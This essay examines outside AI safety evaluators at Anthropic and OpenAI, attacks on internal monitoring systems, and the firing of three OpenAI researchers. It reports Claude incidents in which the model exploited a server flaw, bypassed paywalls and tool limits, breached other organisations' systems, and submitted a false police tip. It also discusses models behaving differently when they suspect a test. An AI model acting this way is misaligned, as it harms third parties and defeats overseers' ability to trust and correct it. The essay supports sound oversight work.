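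The difference between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but Anthropic had tied a threshold for extra caution to this kind of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a conclusion that an outsider with only the public report would have had trouble reaching.

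### Whether the evaluators look at product features

These programmes are about models and company-wide risk. OpenAI's first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". None of the four briefs covers when Codex should ask for approval or how a Dot handles a hostile email.

Anthropic's stated plans are broader. The company says embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about how it builds and deploys models, which could include a change to a default setting. Accenture will test safeguards and knows how businesses use AI, so it might well take an interest in permission settings. But on 22 October, while METR's staff were still working at Anthropic, the company announced that most of its other apps would start in auto mode. METR published no test of that change in October or early November. It published its assessment of how much AI speeds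 up research, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research.

METR has come closest to testing a harness in its work on monitoring, the software that watches what a company's own agents do. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic, and METR published a report on that work on 26 March, two days after auto mode reached its first customers. Anthropic's staff had been using auto mode since January, but METR described its target as internal monitoring and security systems, which may not have included auto mode.

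This kind of work could be extended to new features fairly easily. Employees get features before customers do, so an evaluator who already watches how agents behave inside the company could measure a feature's miss rate during that time. The evaluator's brief would have to include this, and the six METR employees at Anthropic can't examine everything.

Autonomous features may be easier for outsiders to evaluate than the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape. Companies also don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to much of the evaluators' current work, but it applies much less to an approval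 system. Anthropic's claim that auto mode caught 89% of a set of dangerous commands is specific, and an outsider given those commands could check it in an afternoon.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators inside a company rely on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, five weeks before announcing its assessors, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had covered the dismissals a week earlier and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

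OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

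Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

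Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and sharing them with an evaluator carries some risk. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

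The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. The researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to a dismissal has good reason to tell METR less. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI did so, at least partly, the following month.

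OpenAI's November rules cover conversations of this kind. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or rumour. It also lets the company keep a true statement out of a report if no other evidence exists, though Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the programme's conditions unacceptable.

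### What Anthropic found late in its own tests

On the same day that OpenAI defended the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in the fetch tool it uses to open web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

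Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. The model wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street in question, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out using forms. Nobody had anticipated this case, and a list of prohibited actions will always have gaps.

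The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic disclosed it 83 days later, on 9 October. The police said they had treated it as spam but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

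Anthropic took longer to find a more serious case. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August only because they were gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might involve the internet, and found nothing else as serious.

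In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. The error was in the environment, so a better score on a model test wouldn't have prevented it. The January incident also provides modest evidence for outside review, because Anthropic's own staff found it after an outside request led them to recheck records they thought they had covered.

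Anthropic looked for these incidents and published them, and a company that searched less would have had less to report. The cases therefore don't show that Anthropic's testing is worse than its competitors'.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Tests before release have another weakness that better records and more staff wouldn't remove. A model may suspect it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research gives this as one reason why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. When announcing its OpenAI pilot, it added that its earlier work with the company had demonstrated how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

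Testers can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way when it suspects it is being tested, although it may. A model can also consider that possibility without believing it. If a new model breaks fewer rules in a test than an older one did, it may be better behaved, or it may partly have recognised the kind of test it was in.

Discarding runs in which a model says it might be in a test can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. If every run counts, the calculation used for Trajectory Labs' scenarios gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on its true rate of misbehaviour. If a sceptic discards 900 runs because the model said it might be in a test, the limit rises to about 3%. Even in the remaining 100, the model might have suspected a test without saying so.

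An evaluator inside the company can partly avoid this problem by studying real work instead of staged tests. Apollo Research plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their controls while employees were using the models. The equivalent for an approval system would be a careful study of real sessions. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions in May and June was a first attempt.
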